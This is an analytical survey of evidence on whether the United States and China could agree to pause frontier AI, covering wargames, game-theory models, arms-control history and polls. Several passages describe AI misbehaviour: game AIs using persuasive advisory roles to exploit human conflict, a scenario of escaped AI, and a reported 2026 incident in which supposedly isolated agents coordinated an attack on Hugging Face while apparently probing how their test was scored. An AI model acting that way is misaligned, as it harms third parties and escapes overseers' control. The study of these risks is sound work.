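Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, participants in all four runs said that cooperation with China would be vital. But they had no way to arrange it quickly, and wished that the two governments had already set up a back channel for such an emergency. They also worried that China or another state might take advantage of the crisis, and wanted ways to deter that. In one run, participants pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems they would need for any diplomacy.

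To stop an AI that was already loose, participants considered shutting down vulnerable machines, disconnecting infrastructure from networks, capturing a copy of the AI to study, and even using electromagnetic pulse weapons to disable electronics. Smith and colleagues record no proposal to stop developing frontier AI. In every run, some participants wanted a plan for building and deploying AI faster during a cyberattack, because they expected to need it for defence.

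This is a problem for stories in which a warning shot leads straight to a treaty. In one of Scher and Thiergart's short futures, an escaped AI kills hundreds and both governments agree to restrict training. RAND's participants faced something similar and concentrated on defence. But they had only two hours and were in the middle of an emergency. They were asked how to prevent future attacks, but officials might not seriously consider a pause until months later, after the emergency had passed. A hotline set up beforehand might help governments discuss a pause sooner.

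Another RAND scenario deals more directly with whether to race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. An American company then claims to have AGI already and asks the government for help. Participants often wanted to invest more, relax energy rules or give companies access to government data. Those who cared most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those who stressed the danger of AI itself leaned towards an understanding with China, even if the United States lost some of its advantage.

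The participants had the same briefing and still disagreed about this. Predd and colleagues found that it also mattered whether people thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. These discussions give some support to Kokotajlo's expectation that leaders will want a deal once they fear losing control of AI. They also suggest that a president's choice of advisers could determine whether the president seeks a deal at all, before any talks with Beijing.

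RAND has held many more of these exercises. Rich Girven, who works on the programme, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year, with more than 1,400 player-hours, and wrote that the goal was to prepare rather than to predict. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs in which senior officials, analysts and other experts responded to a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the total has since reached the hundreds, and the players include international partners.

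### When Washington wants a pause, and when Beijing does

In the AI Futures Project's games, people in the same room play the United States, China, Europe, the leading AI companies and the AI safety community, and one player controls the AI systems. That player draws the AIs' goals from a range that includes aligned, misaligned and mixed goals. Sentient Futures adapted the game for its *AGI × Animals Wargame*, which took four rounds and three hours.

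A player who took part in two of the AI Futures Project's sessions said they ended differently. One began much like Plan A. The American leadership, which was more competent and more worried about AI than the player expects the real one to be, led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

In the other session, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and worried one. It wanted to avoid both an AI catastrophe and American domination. Everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real life, and the AIs won easily.

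The player attributes this to the United States having much more to bargain with. In the American-led session, the United States could carry on if talks failed and probably win the race, at some risk of losing control of its AI. China would therefore have accepted almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. It made a counterproposal, but even trading partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In "Optimal China", where China wanted the pause, it had little to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't take the danger seriously.

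Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly and pushed harder for an early deal. It had little time, since the game starts only about nine months before superintelligence. China might also have threatened war, as it does in several of the stories described earlier. Missiles did destroy data centres in this game, but that didn't lead to a pause.

The AIs also made late diplomacy harder. They were so persuasive that everyone with power had AI advisers, and they used any conflict between humans to pursue their own goals. The player wasn't sure that real systems would be this persuasive. If they were, a government that waited until the last months might be taking advice on whether to sign from AIs with a stake in the decision.

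Two sessions can't show how much of the difference came from the change of roles, because the people, their tactics and the AIs' goals may have mattered just as much. The American-led session also started with a president who wanted a pause, so it tested only whether others would go along. Kokotajlo says that players in the group's games generally do sometimes agree to a global shutdown, but usually too late. "Sometimes" could mean one game in three or one in twenty, and it matters how many of those games started with an unusually wise government.

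| Exercise | Sessions described | Players | Length | What happened to the idea of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Usually 8–12, as governments and companies | About 4.5 hours on average | A few agreements, with frequent defections |
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 in total, all as American officials | 2 hours | Wanted China's help, but recorded no proposal to stop development |
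| RAND, Two Moonshots | 6 | American advisers | 2 hours | Split between racing and an understanding with China |
| AI Futures Project, American-led | 1 | Governments, companies, safety community and AIs | A few hours | A successful pause |
| AI Futures Project, "Optimal China" | 1 | The same roles | A few hours | No pause, and the AIs won |

### How far to trust the results

The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising helped design the game, ran it, and wrote about it from memory and some notes. They filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also shared lessons with one another along the way, so their impressions aren't independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all this and say the facilitators may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

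A facilitator's estimate can also decide a whole game. Near the end of the Singapore Agreement game, the American team offered to submit to Chinese rule to stop the fighting. The facilitator gave the offer a very low chance of success, and it failed. A different facilitator might have given it better odds, and the game could then have ended in peace.

The choice of players also makes these games weaker evidence of how governments would act. At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included people who worked on AI or were training to, and all five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. Such players are probably more willing to pause than a real government would be, so their agreement to a pause is weak evidence that presidents would agree to one. Their refusal to delay a dangerous system is stronger evidence that governments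 would refuse too, although the players had come to play a competitive game and some may have wanted to see what would happen.

None of the 43 games took place in China. Twenty-one were in Britain, seven in the United States, seven in other countries and eight entirely online. Most players came from Europe and North America, and many felt less comfortable playing Chinese roles. In these games China usually took AI safety at least as seriously as the United States did and behaved more predictably. This mainly reflects how Western players imagine the Chinese government, though it may be accurate.

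If 40 teams each had a 7% chance of delaying a finished system, and the games were independent, the probability that none would delay is 0.93^40, or about 5%. So if none of 40 teams delayed, teams like these would probably delay less than 7% of the time. The games shared facilitators and rules, so the true upper limit is higher, but a strong tendency to delay would almost certainly have shown up.

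The finding that players often break agreements is based on far fewer cases, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't give a number. If players had broken four of five agreements, the true rate of defection could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 99%. A negotiator could conclude from this that cheating is a serious problem, but couldn't predict how long a treaty would last.

Players also don't face the real consequences of their decisions. A real president who agreed to a pause would face falling markets, angry companies and a suspicious Congress, while a player faces an election that depends on a dice roll. Games may therefore make signing look too easy. They may also make war look too likely, since nobody dies when a player uses nuclear weapons to save a losing position. And because players know which turn is the last, a team can cheat on that turn without others being able to punish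 it later, whereas a real government would still have to deal with other countries afterwards.

Better-designed games could address some of these problems. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran crisis games as a randomised trial with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* explains that the researchers varied how much each group knew about a rival's military use of AI. To study a pause in the same way, researchers could give many groups the same crisis, offer reliable inspections to half of them at random, and count how many signed a pause agreement and how many cheated. The players still wouldn't be national leaders, but it would be much harder to attribute any difference between the groups to the facilitator.

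## Game theory on when rivals prefer stopping to racing

In a tabletop exercise, people decide what each side does. A game theory model instead gives each side a numerical payoff for every combination of choices and assumes it picks the choice with the higher payoff. The payoffs are assumptions, but a reader can change one and see whether a pause still makes sense.

### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

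*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, argues that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the risk of losing control of AI is small. People who think a pause is hopeless often describe the race as this kind of dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both stopped, but each does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race.

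Suppose, for illustration, that a country gains 10 points if it builds a superintelligence it can control and loses 10 if its rival does. If the first country to build one loses control of it, both lose 90. If both pause, both get 0. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

Let p be the chance that the winner loses control. If p is 5%, a country that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90, which is 5. Its paused rival's expected payoff is 0.95 × (−10) − 0.05 × 90, which is −14. If both race, the expected gain from winning and the expected loss from losing cancel out, so each expects −4.5 from the risk of disaster. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

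| p = 5% | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| United States races | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

The United States does better by racing whether China pauses (a payoff of 5 rather than 0) or races (−4.5 rather than −14). China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get −4.5 each, though each would have got 0 if both had paused.

Now suppose both governments believe that p is 20%.

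| p = 20% | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| United States races | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

The United States now does better by pausing if China pauses, because the risk of disaster outweighs the gain from winning the race, but it still does better by racing if China races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. The outcome is stable whether both countries pause or both race, but each prefers that both pause.

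The game changes when the risk of disaster, p, reaches the point where racing alone is worth the same as a mutual pause. If winning gains W and disaster loses D, that point is W/(W + D). It is 10% here because disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. It would be 50% if disaster were as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it were 99 times as bad. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so the post argues that company leaders like them should consider a deal with China possible.

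But both governments have to believe this. If Washington thinks p is 20% and Beijing thinks it is 5%, China races whatever the United States does, and the United States then races too. Leaders may also value winning differently than their countries do. A commenter on the post pointed out that superintelligence might save a leader from ageing and death, which would make winning worth much more to them.

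### How much trust a pause needs

In a stag hunt, each side has to guess what the other will do. With the payoffs in the second table, the United States should pause if it thinks China is more than 44% likely to pause. That threshold is about 81% when p is 12% and falls to 11% when p is 50%. Growing fear of AI therefore keeps making a pause easier even after the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma.

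A country that fears losing to its rival needs more confidence that the rival will pause too. The post is right that the penalty for losing doesn't affect the 10% threshold, but it does affect how much a country risks by pausing alone. If the penalty were 50 points instead of 10, the United States would need to be 71% sure that China would pause in the second table, not 44%. An American official who dreads a Chinese victory could still accept a pause, but would reasonably ask for better inspections.

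Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, conclude that rivals face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, without estimating p. They borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well-informed, rational and concerned above all with survival.

Those assumptions make winning much less attractive. A rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the Americans finished. A system that could defeat every army would also be extremely dangerous if its developers lost control of it. Its abilities would probably have to grow very fast to gain such an advantage over everyone else, leaving little time to make it safe. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow American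 democracy.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with payoffs to a state of 10 if both sides pause, 2 if it races while its rival pauses, 1 if both race and 0 if it pauses while its rival races. With those payoffs, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than one-in-nine likely to do the same. This low threshold supports their claim that verification can be far from perfect, but only because they made a mutual pause worth so much more than racing alone.

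Another example is less favourable to a pause. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider Chinese supremacy as bad as extinction, they will build it, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement would have to bring the chance of China building it below 10% for them to stop.

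The argument is weaker for leaders who want supremacy as well as safety, or who think the rival wouldn't dare attack. Katzke and Futerman expect that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI, but concede that this would get harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less compute.

### Slowing down, and pausing from behind

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) studies something closer to a managed slowdown. In their model, one of two countries is certain to build AGI, and each chooses only between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one.

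The first country to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both lose c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the left side is 24, so both countries keeping to the normal pace becomes stable when c is above 24.

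Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again each round, with some chance that AGI arrives in that round. Going slowly is easier to sustain if countries gain more from it in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Suppose c is 4, so that accelerating has a net attraction of 20. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, a country has to gain about 2.2 points more per round from going slowly than from accelerating. At a 50% chance, it has to gain 20 more. A slowdown therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It may be harder still in practice, because companies that release stronger models tend to earn more before AGI arrives.

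*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, also suggests that accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which one country can be ahead. A country that races accepts a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, while one that pauses gives up speed to make its AI safe. They measure the harm from a disaster as a multiple of the value of winning.

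In a winner-takes-all race between two equal rivals, where skill and speed mostly decide the outcome, the preprint's formulas imply that both race if disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if the other does. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Sharing the benefits helps by lowering the first threshold, which would fall to about 0.8 if the loser still got 30% of the prize.

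Now suppose one country is far enough ahead to have a 90% chance of winning if both race or both pause. It pauses, whatever its rival does, once disaster would be about as bad as winning would be good. The country behind keeps racing until disaster would be 3.7 times as bad as winning would be good. Between those two thresholds, the leader pauses and the other country tries to overtake it.

In Plan A and many of the other scenarios, by contrast, the leading country is the reluctant one. The difference comes from the terms of each deal. The pause that Roussel and colleagues consider is temporary and preserves the lead, so the leading country will probably still win afterwards. Plan A enforces a rough tie, which gives China more to gain and the United States more to lose. A negotiator could therefore change which country resists by changing how much of the lead the deal preserves.

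### When cheating pays

A signed agreement adds the option of cheating. Suppose a state that cheats is caught with probability d, losing L if it is caught and gaining G if it is not. It complies when (1 − d)G is less than dL, which means d is greater than G/(G + L). With a G of 100 and an L of 50, d must exceed about 67%, and raising G to 1,000 raises that threshold to about 95%.

The formula assumes that a country gains from undetected cheating, which may not be true in a stag hunt. In the 20% table, a country that secretly races while its rival pauses gets −10 instead of 0, so it wouldn't want to cheat even if nobody checked. Inspections would still be useful because they reassure each side that the other is pausing.

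The formula also leaves out false alarms. If an honest state had a 5% chance of being wrongly accused each year, it would have a 40% chance of being wrongly accused at least once in ten years. L is a real loss only if the other government acts on what it finds.

It also leaves out time. If inspectors have a 5% chance of finding a secret project each month, they will catch 71% of projects that take two years but only 46% of those that take one. In the example where deterrence requires a two-thirds chance of detection, they would deter only the longer projects. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that agreements resting on verification alone would become unstable if states thought a cheater could win before others responded. If detection were nearly instant, the cheater might have only hours before others responded.

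*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds this delay into a model of a pause. In Gan's illustration, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1.0. The gain from cheating undetected (G) is therefore 0.7 and the loss if caught (L) is 1.5, so a detection probability of 32% is enough to deter cheating. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that would be in serious danger if it misjudged its rival's incentives would want much better inspections.

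The model uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that the country behind would need about 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. If both countries keep adding compute during the pause, a secret project could catch up faster, in 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors then have to work faster, which raises the cost of monitoring, and 18.9 months into the pause that cost exceeds what each country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out a deal from the start.

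This favours the draft treaty's power to cap chip production over Plan A's continued building of data centres. But Gan had no evidence for setting the payoffs, so the exact number of months means little. Gan also assumes that a cheater wins if it overtakes the paused leader. In the simulation, a leader that waits out a 36-month pause still reaches the final milestone first. If the winner is whoever finishes first, the country behind gains much less from advancing in secret.

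In Gan's simulations, the benefit of a pause also depends heavily on what happens afterwards. When both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If both pause for a year and continue safety research, it falls to 27%. The leader could get almost the same result, 29%, by pausing alone for a year, but if it waited longer, the other country would overtake it. After a two-year pause by both, the risk is 7% if the danger ends once one country finishes, but 79% if both carry on to the end. An agreement to pause for two years that then lets both sides finish separately might therefore achieve very little.

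### More rivals, and what they know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known early model of an AI race, includes more than two teams. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its skill minus its safety, builds the first powerful AI. If that team's safety level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

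In the model, if the winner's AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster, so when e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Teams in the model can't agree to stop, so it shows how dangerous the race is but not whether a pause would hold.

With e at 1 and µ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

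| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, because each team is less likely to win and gives up less by taking risks. An exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. Adding teams then makes it more likely that the winner is highly skilled, and such a team can be careful without losing the race.

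Knowing more about the teams' skill levels also usually increases the risk of disaster. If everyone knows that the leading team is 0.3 ahead, that team can stay in front only by cutting its safety to 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to take that risk. But when enmity and the importance of skill are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's skill level than for each to know only its own.

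This is a problem for a pause agreement, because inspections can show how close the two sides are. That does little harm while the agreement holds. But if the agreement broke down, two governments that knew they were almost level might race more recklessly than two that did not know. Total research transparency, as in Plan A, would make this problem worse.

Gan models only two countries, as do Roussel and colleagues, who expect more players to make a pause harder. One reason is that each additional country is another that might cheat. Suppose each country keeps its promise with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, and one country cheating is enough to ruin the pause. With one partner, a country can be 95% confident that the pause will hold. With five partners, its confidence falls to 77%. In the earlier illustration, when p was 12%, a country needed to be about 81% confident,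 so it would pause with one partner but not with five.

However, more signatories also mean fewer outsiders, and any country left out to simplify the agreement can legally continue developing frontier AI. Finke assumes that China and all NATO members sign, so that the only countries outside the agreement are much less able to develop it.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), Amadori and colleagues examine what happens if countries don't coordinate. They assume that access to AI largely determines which countries prevail, and that the best AI systems also improve AI the fastest. Under these assumptions, the leader's advantage grows until that country can dominate all the others.

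Smaller powers can do little about this. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could delay a superpower by cutting off parts of its chip supply, but the superpower would probably build its own supply chain within a few years. Some smaller powers might ally with one superpower and hope it wins. Amadori and colleagues assume no coordination, so their work isn't evidence that a pause would fail. It does suggest that a country falling behind has to bargain or attack early.

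In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of attack could hold back the race. They think no superpower would wait for a rival to finish a superintelligence, because the rival could dominate the others if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. States would therefore disable threatening projects through secret sabotage, cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

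Sabotage works much like a penalty for cheating in the payoff table. At a p of 5%, racing alone was worth 5 points. If an attack would leave the racing country with −5 instead, pausing becomes the better choice once the chance of attack exceeds 50%. This requires no signed agreement, but each government still has to find out what the other is building. Without inspectors, it has to rely on spies, and a mistake could lead to an attack on a country that was doing nothing threatening.

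Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), accept that mutual sabotage would slow both sides down. But they object that it could lead to a wider military conflict, especially if companies protected their projects so well that only missiles could stop them. The same protections keep thieves and terrorists from stealing the models, which puts security experts in a difficult position.

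Timing an attack is also a problem. An early attack risks war over a project that might never have succeeded, while a late one may fail to stop it. During an intelligence explosion, a government might have only weeks to decide. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of attack.

Katzke and Futerman describe how a war could start if a government convinced itself that a limited strike on data centres would stay limited, and that even some risk of nuclear war was better than letting its rival win. MAIM can deter only if leaders are willing to consider such a strike, but leaders who are willing to consider it may also carry it out on weak evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. In such a crisis, a government could easily mistake an attack on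 a data centre for the start of an invasion.

Sabotage is most likely to produce a pause if both governments know which projects would provoke an attack, can check that the other is not running any, and have ways to respond short of war. They would have to talk to each other to arrange most of this. If they only made threats, they might hold back while superintelligence seemed distant and then go to war when one of them came close to building it.

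## Arms control history, opinion surveys and recent diplomacy

Governments have negotiated limits on nuclear and biological weapons since 1946. That history gives some evidence about whether a leading country will give up its lead, whether inspectors can catch cheating, and how long a deal might last. Opinion polls and the diplomacy of 2026 give more direct evidence about AI.

### The Baruch Plan

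In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority should own or control every mine and plant that could help make a bomb. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and get rid of the ones it had. Baruch built on the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, in which American officials and scientists argued that inspections alone would not be enough. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess at its owner's intentions. Inspectors would have much the same problem telling whether a data center is training an AI model or serving customers.

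The Soviet Union replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order, so that all countries would first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and then work out inspections. Neither side wanted to go first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its unfinished bomb project, while American scientists kept everything they had learned. Baruch also insisted that no country could veto punishment for a violation, which the Soviet Union, usually outvoted at the UN, would not accept. The commission approved his plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

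Plan A addresses the Soviet complaints better than the Baruch Plan did. The United States and China would stop at the same time, and American companies would publish their research, so China would not remain behind. MIRI's draft treaty gives each power a veto, which would have satisfied Stalin on that point but leaves nobody able to punish either of them. Both proposals would require more of the United States than Baruch offered, which makes American consent harder to imagine.

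The comparison with the atomic bomb fails on what governments could expect from the technology. By 1946 governments knew that the bomb worked and that it did nothing until someone used it. Soviet leaders had good reason to think that a bomb of their own would protect them. A government that builds a superintelligence can't be sure of controlling it, so catching up with a rival might not make that government safer.

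### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty existed. His advisers thought that nuclear weapons made them unnecessary and that much weaker countries could afford to copy them. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Kokotajlo now prefers this order for AI, with a unilateral step first and a treaty afterward.

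The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto. The Soviet Union signed, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the programme carried on. Western governments learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Negotiators later spent more than six years on an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that it would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats. The Convention is still in force, and more than 180 countries belong to it.

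Scher relies heavily on whistleblowers to find secret AI research. In the Soviet case, it took 14 years for a well-placed whistleblower to come forward, and a secret AI project might need only a few hundred people. However, Soviet scientists could not easily leave the country, and no treaty offered them money or asylum. Offering such rewards might work better, but whistleblowers would have to come forward much sooner than they did in the Soviet case.

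Sverdlovsk is also the closest of these cases to a developer losing control of its own system. The victims were the Soviet government's own citizens, and it hid the accident and continued its weapons program. An AI system that copied itself onto foreign servers would be harder to hide, but one that did its damage inside a secret project might alarm nobody else. Nixon also thought he didn't need the germ weapons he gave up, whereas companies and armies expect AI to be enormously useful.

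### START and New START

Plan A most resembles the nuclear treaties in which Washington and Moscow accepted equal limits and inspected each other. START, which Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed in 1991, was in force from 1994 to 2009 and limited each side to 6,000 warheads. New START, in force from 2011, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads under different counting rules. Both governments had more weapons than they needed, the weapons were expensive, and equal cuts barely changed the balance between them. Even so, they signed START nearly 22 years after they began talks on limiting nuclear missiles, and AI negotiators have far less time than that if Kokotajlo is right about 2028.

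Under New START, the United States and Russia could count each other's missile silos and submarines by satellite. They also exchanged lists of their forces twice a year and notified each other when they moved or destroyed a missile. Each side could carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, and together they carried out more than 300 in total.

Inspections under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never restarted. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used, so it expired in February 2026. When Trump met Xi and Putin together in November, the three agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according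 to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Each treaty was formally in force for about 15 years. Plan A gives its deal about an even chance of surviving ten years, and two treaties are too few to show whether that estimate is too low. New START's inspections lasted only nine years. They ended because of a pandemic and a war, and Kokotajlo worries that a quarrel over Taiwan could end an AI deal in the same way.

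Missiles are much easier to limit than AI. A country that hid warheads equal to 1% of its New START limit would have had about 15 extra, which would hardly have changed the nuclear balance. A gap of 1% in the records of one large data centre could hide a forbidden training run. Hidden chips also become more useful as algorithms improve, while a missile in a silo stays as powerful as it was when the treaty began.

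### The Iran nuclear deal

By 2013 sanctions had badly cut Iran's oil income, and Western governments feared they would face either an Iranian bomb or a war to prevent one. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from many of the sanctions. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% suitable for a weapon, and could keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. Scher and colleagues similarly calculate how long a hidden cluster would need for a forbidden training run.

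Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had cameras and seals in Iran's nuclear plants and daily access to its main enrichment site. Iran had at most 24 days to let them into a suspected secret site. The inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump still withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, less than two and a half years after the limits took effect. He objected that some of the limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover Iran's missiles. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and UN sanctions returned that September.

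The Iran nuclear deal failed after an American election. Inspectors had found no serious cheating, so better verification would not have saved it. President Obama had not asked the Senate to approve it as a treaty, which takes a two-thirds majority, and his successor could therefore withdraw without the Senate's approval. A president in a hurry to stop an intelligence explosion might also bypass the Senate, and the next president could then withdraw just as easily.

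Under the 2015 nuclear deal, only Iran, the weaker party, accepted limits and foreign inspectors. In a pause, the United States and China would each have to accept limits and foreign inspectors.

In all four cases, governments expected to control their own weapons, so a country could hope to gain by cheating undetected. Superintelligence may be different, but only if leaders believe they could lose control of it. Soviet officials kept working with anthrax even after it had killed people in one of their own cities. Governments also controlled nuclear weapons from the start, so they never had to persuade private companies to stop selling them.

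### What the public says about a pause

In polls, most Americans support slowing AI, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the question. YouGov asked about a pause soon after the open letter of March 2023, as did the research group Rethink Priorities in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023). Gallup and the Future of Life Institute published surveys in 2025. The institute organised the open letter, and it campaigns against a race to superintelligence.

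| Survey | Sample | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, after reading that over 1,000 technology leaders had called for one | 69% in favour |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Whether they supported a pause on some AI research, after reading both sides of the debate | 51% in favour, 25% against |
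| Gallup, 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Whether to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% chose "never" or not until it is proven safe and controllable |

The two surveys from 2023 differ by 18 points. In a sample of 2,444 people, chance would account for about two points, so most of the gap probably comes from wording and other differences in method.

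The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it is proven safe. Either group might still want companies to keep improving today's models. Gallup also found that 79% of Americans thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. If 80% want safety rules even if they slow development, and 79% want the lead, at least 59% want both. A politician could use the same survey to argue for or against a treaty. None of these questions mentioned Chinese inspectors or falling share prices, and people answered them before the attack on Hugging Face.

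Evidence from China is thinner. In April 2023 Yi Zeng and colleagues at the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing asked 566 people about the same open letter. About 27% supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and about 6% supported a six-month pause on all research into large models. More than 90% wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework for large models used in public services. The poll was not nationally representative, but its pattern of strong support for rules and much weaker support for a pause is plausible. It is consistent with a 2024 Ipsos survey in which 83% of respondents in China thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos's Chinese respondents, however, are more urban and better educated than the country as a whole.

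People can also tell pollsters that they want a pause and then vote on other issues. KJZZ reports that voters from both parties opposed unlimited data centre growth in the American midterm elections of November 2026, and communities have complained mainly about noise and environmental damage. This supports Ngo's view that domestic concerns may shape AI policy more than fear of superintelligence or China.

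### Warning shot and alarm in 2026

In many of the scenarios, a warning shot causes alarm, which leads to talks and then a deal. By early December 2026, real events had reached the talks stage.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Nearest step in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Warning shot |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training | A company stops |
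| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Alarm |
| 25 September | The United States announces an AI dialogue and an incident channel with China | Talks |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord | Domestic rules, but without legal force |
| 19–20 November | Trump meets Xi in Shenzhen and then promises "joint guardrails" | Talks |
| Not reached | Binding limits on frontier AI, with inspections | Deal |

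METR, which investigated the July attack, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. RAND's players had spent much of their time arguing about who was behind an attack, and here even the developer needed about a week to find out. Fictional warning shots are often deadlier and easier to interpret. Nobody died in this attack, and METR thought the agents had mostly been trying to learn how their test was scored.

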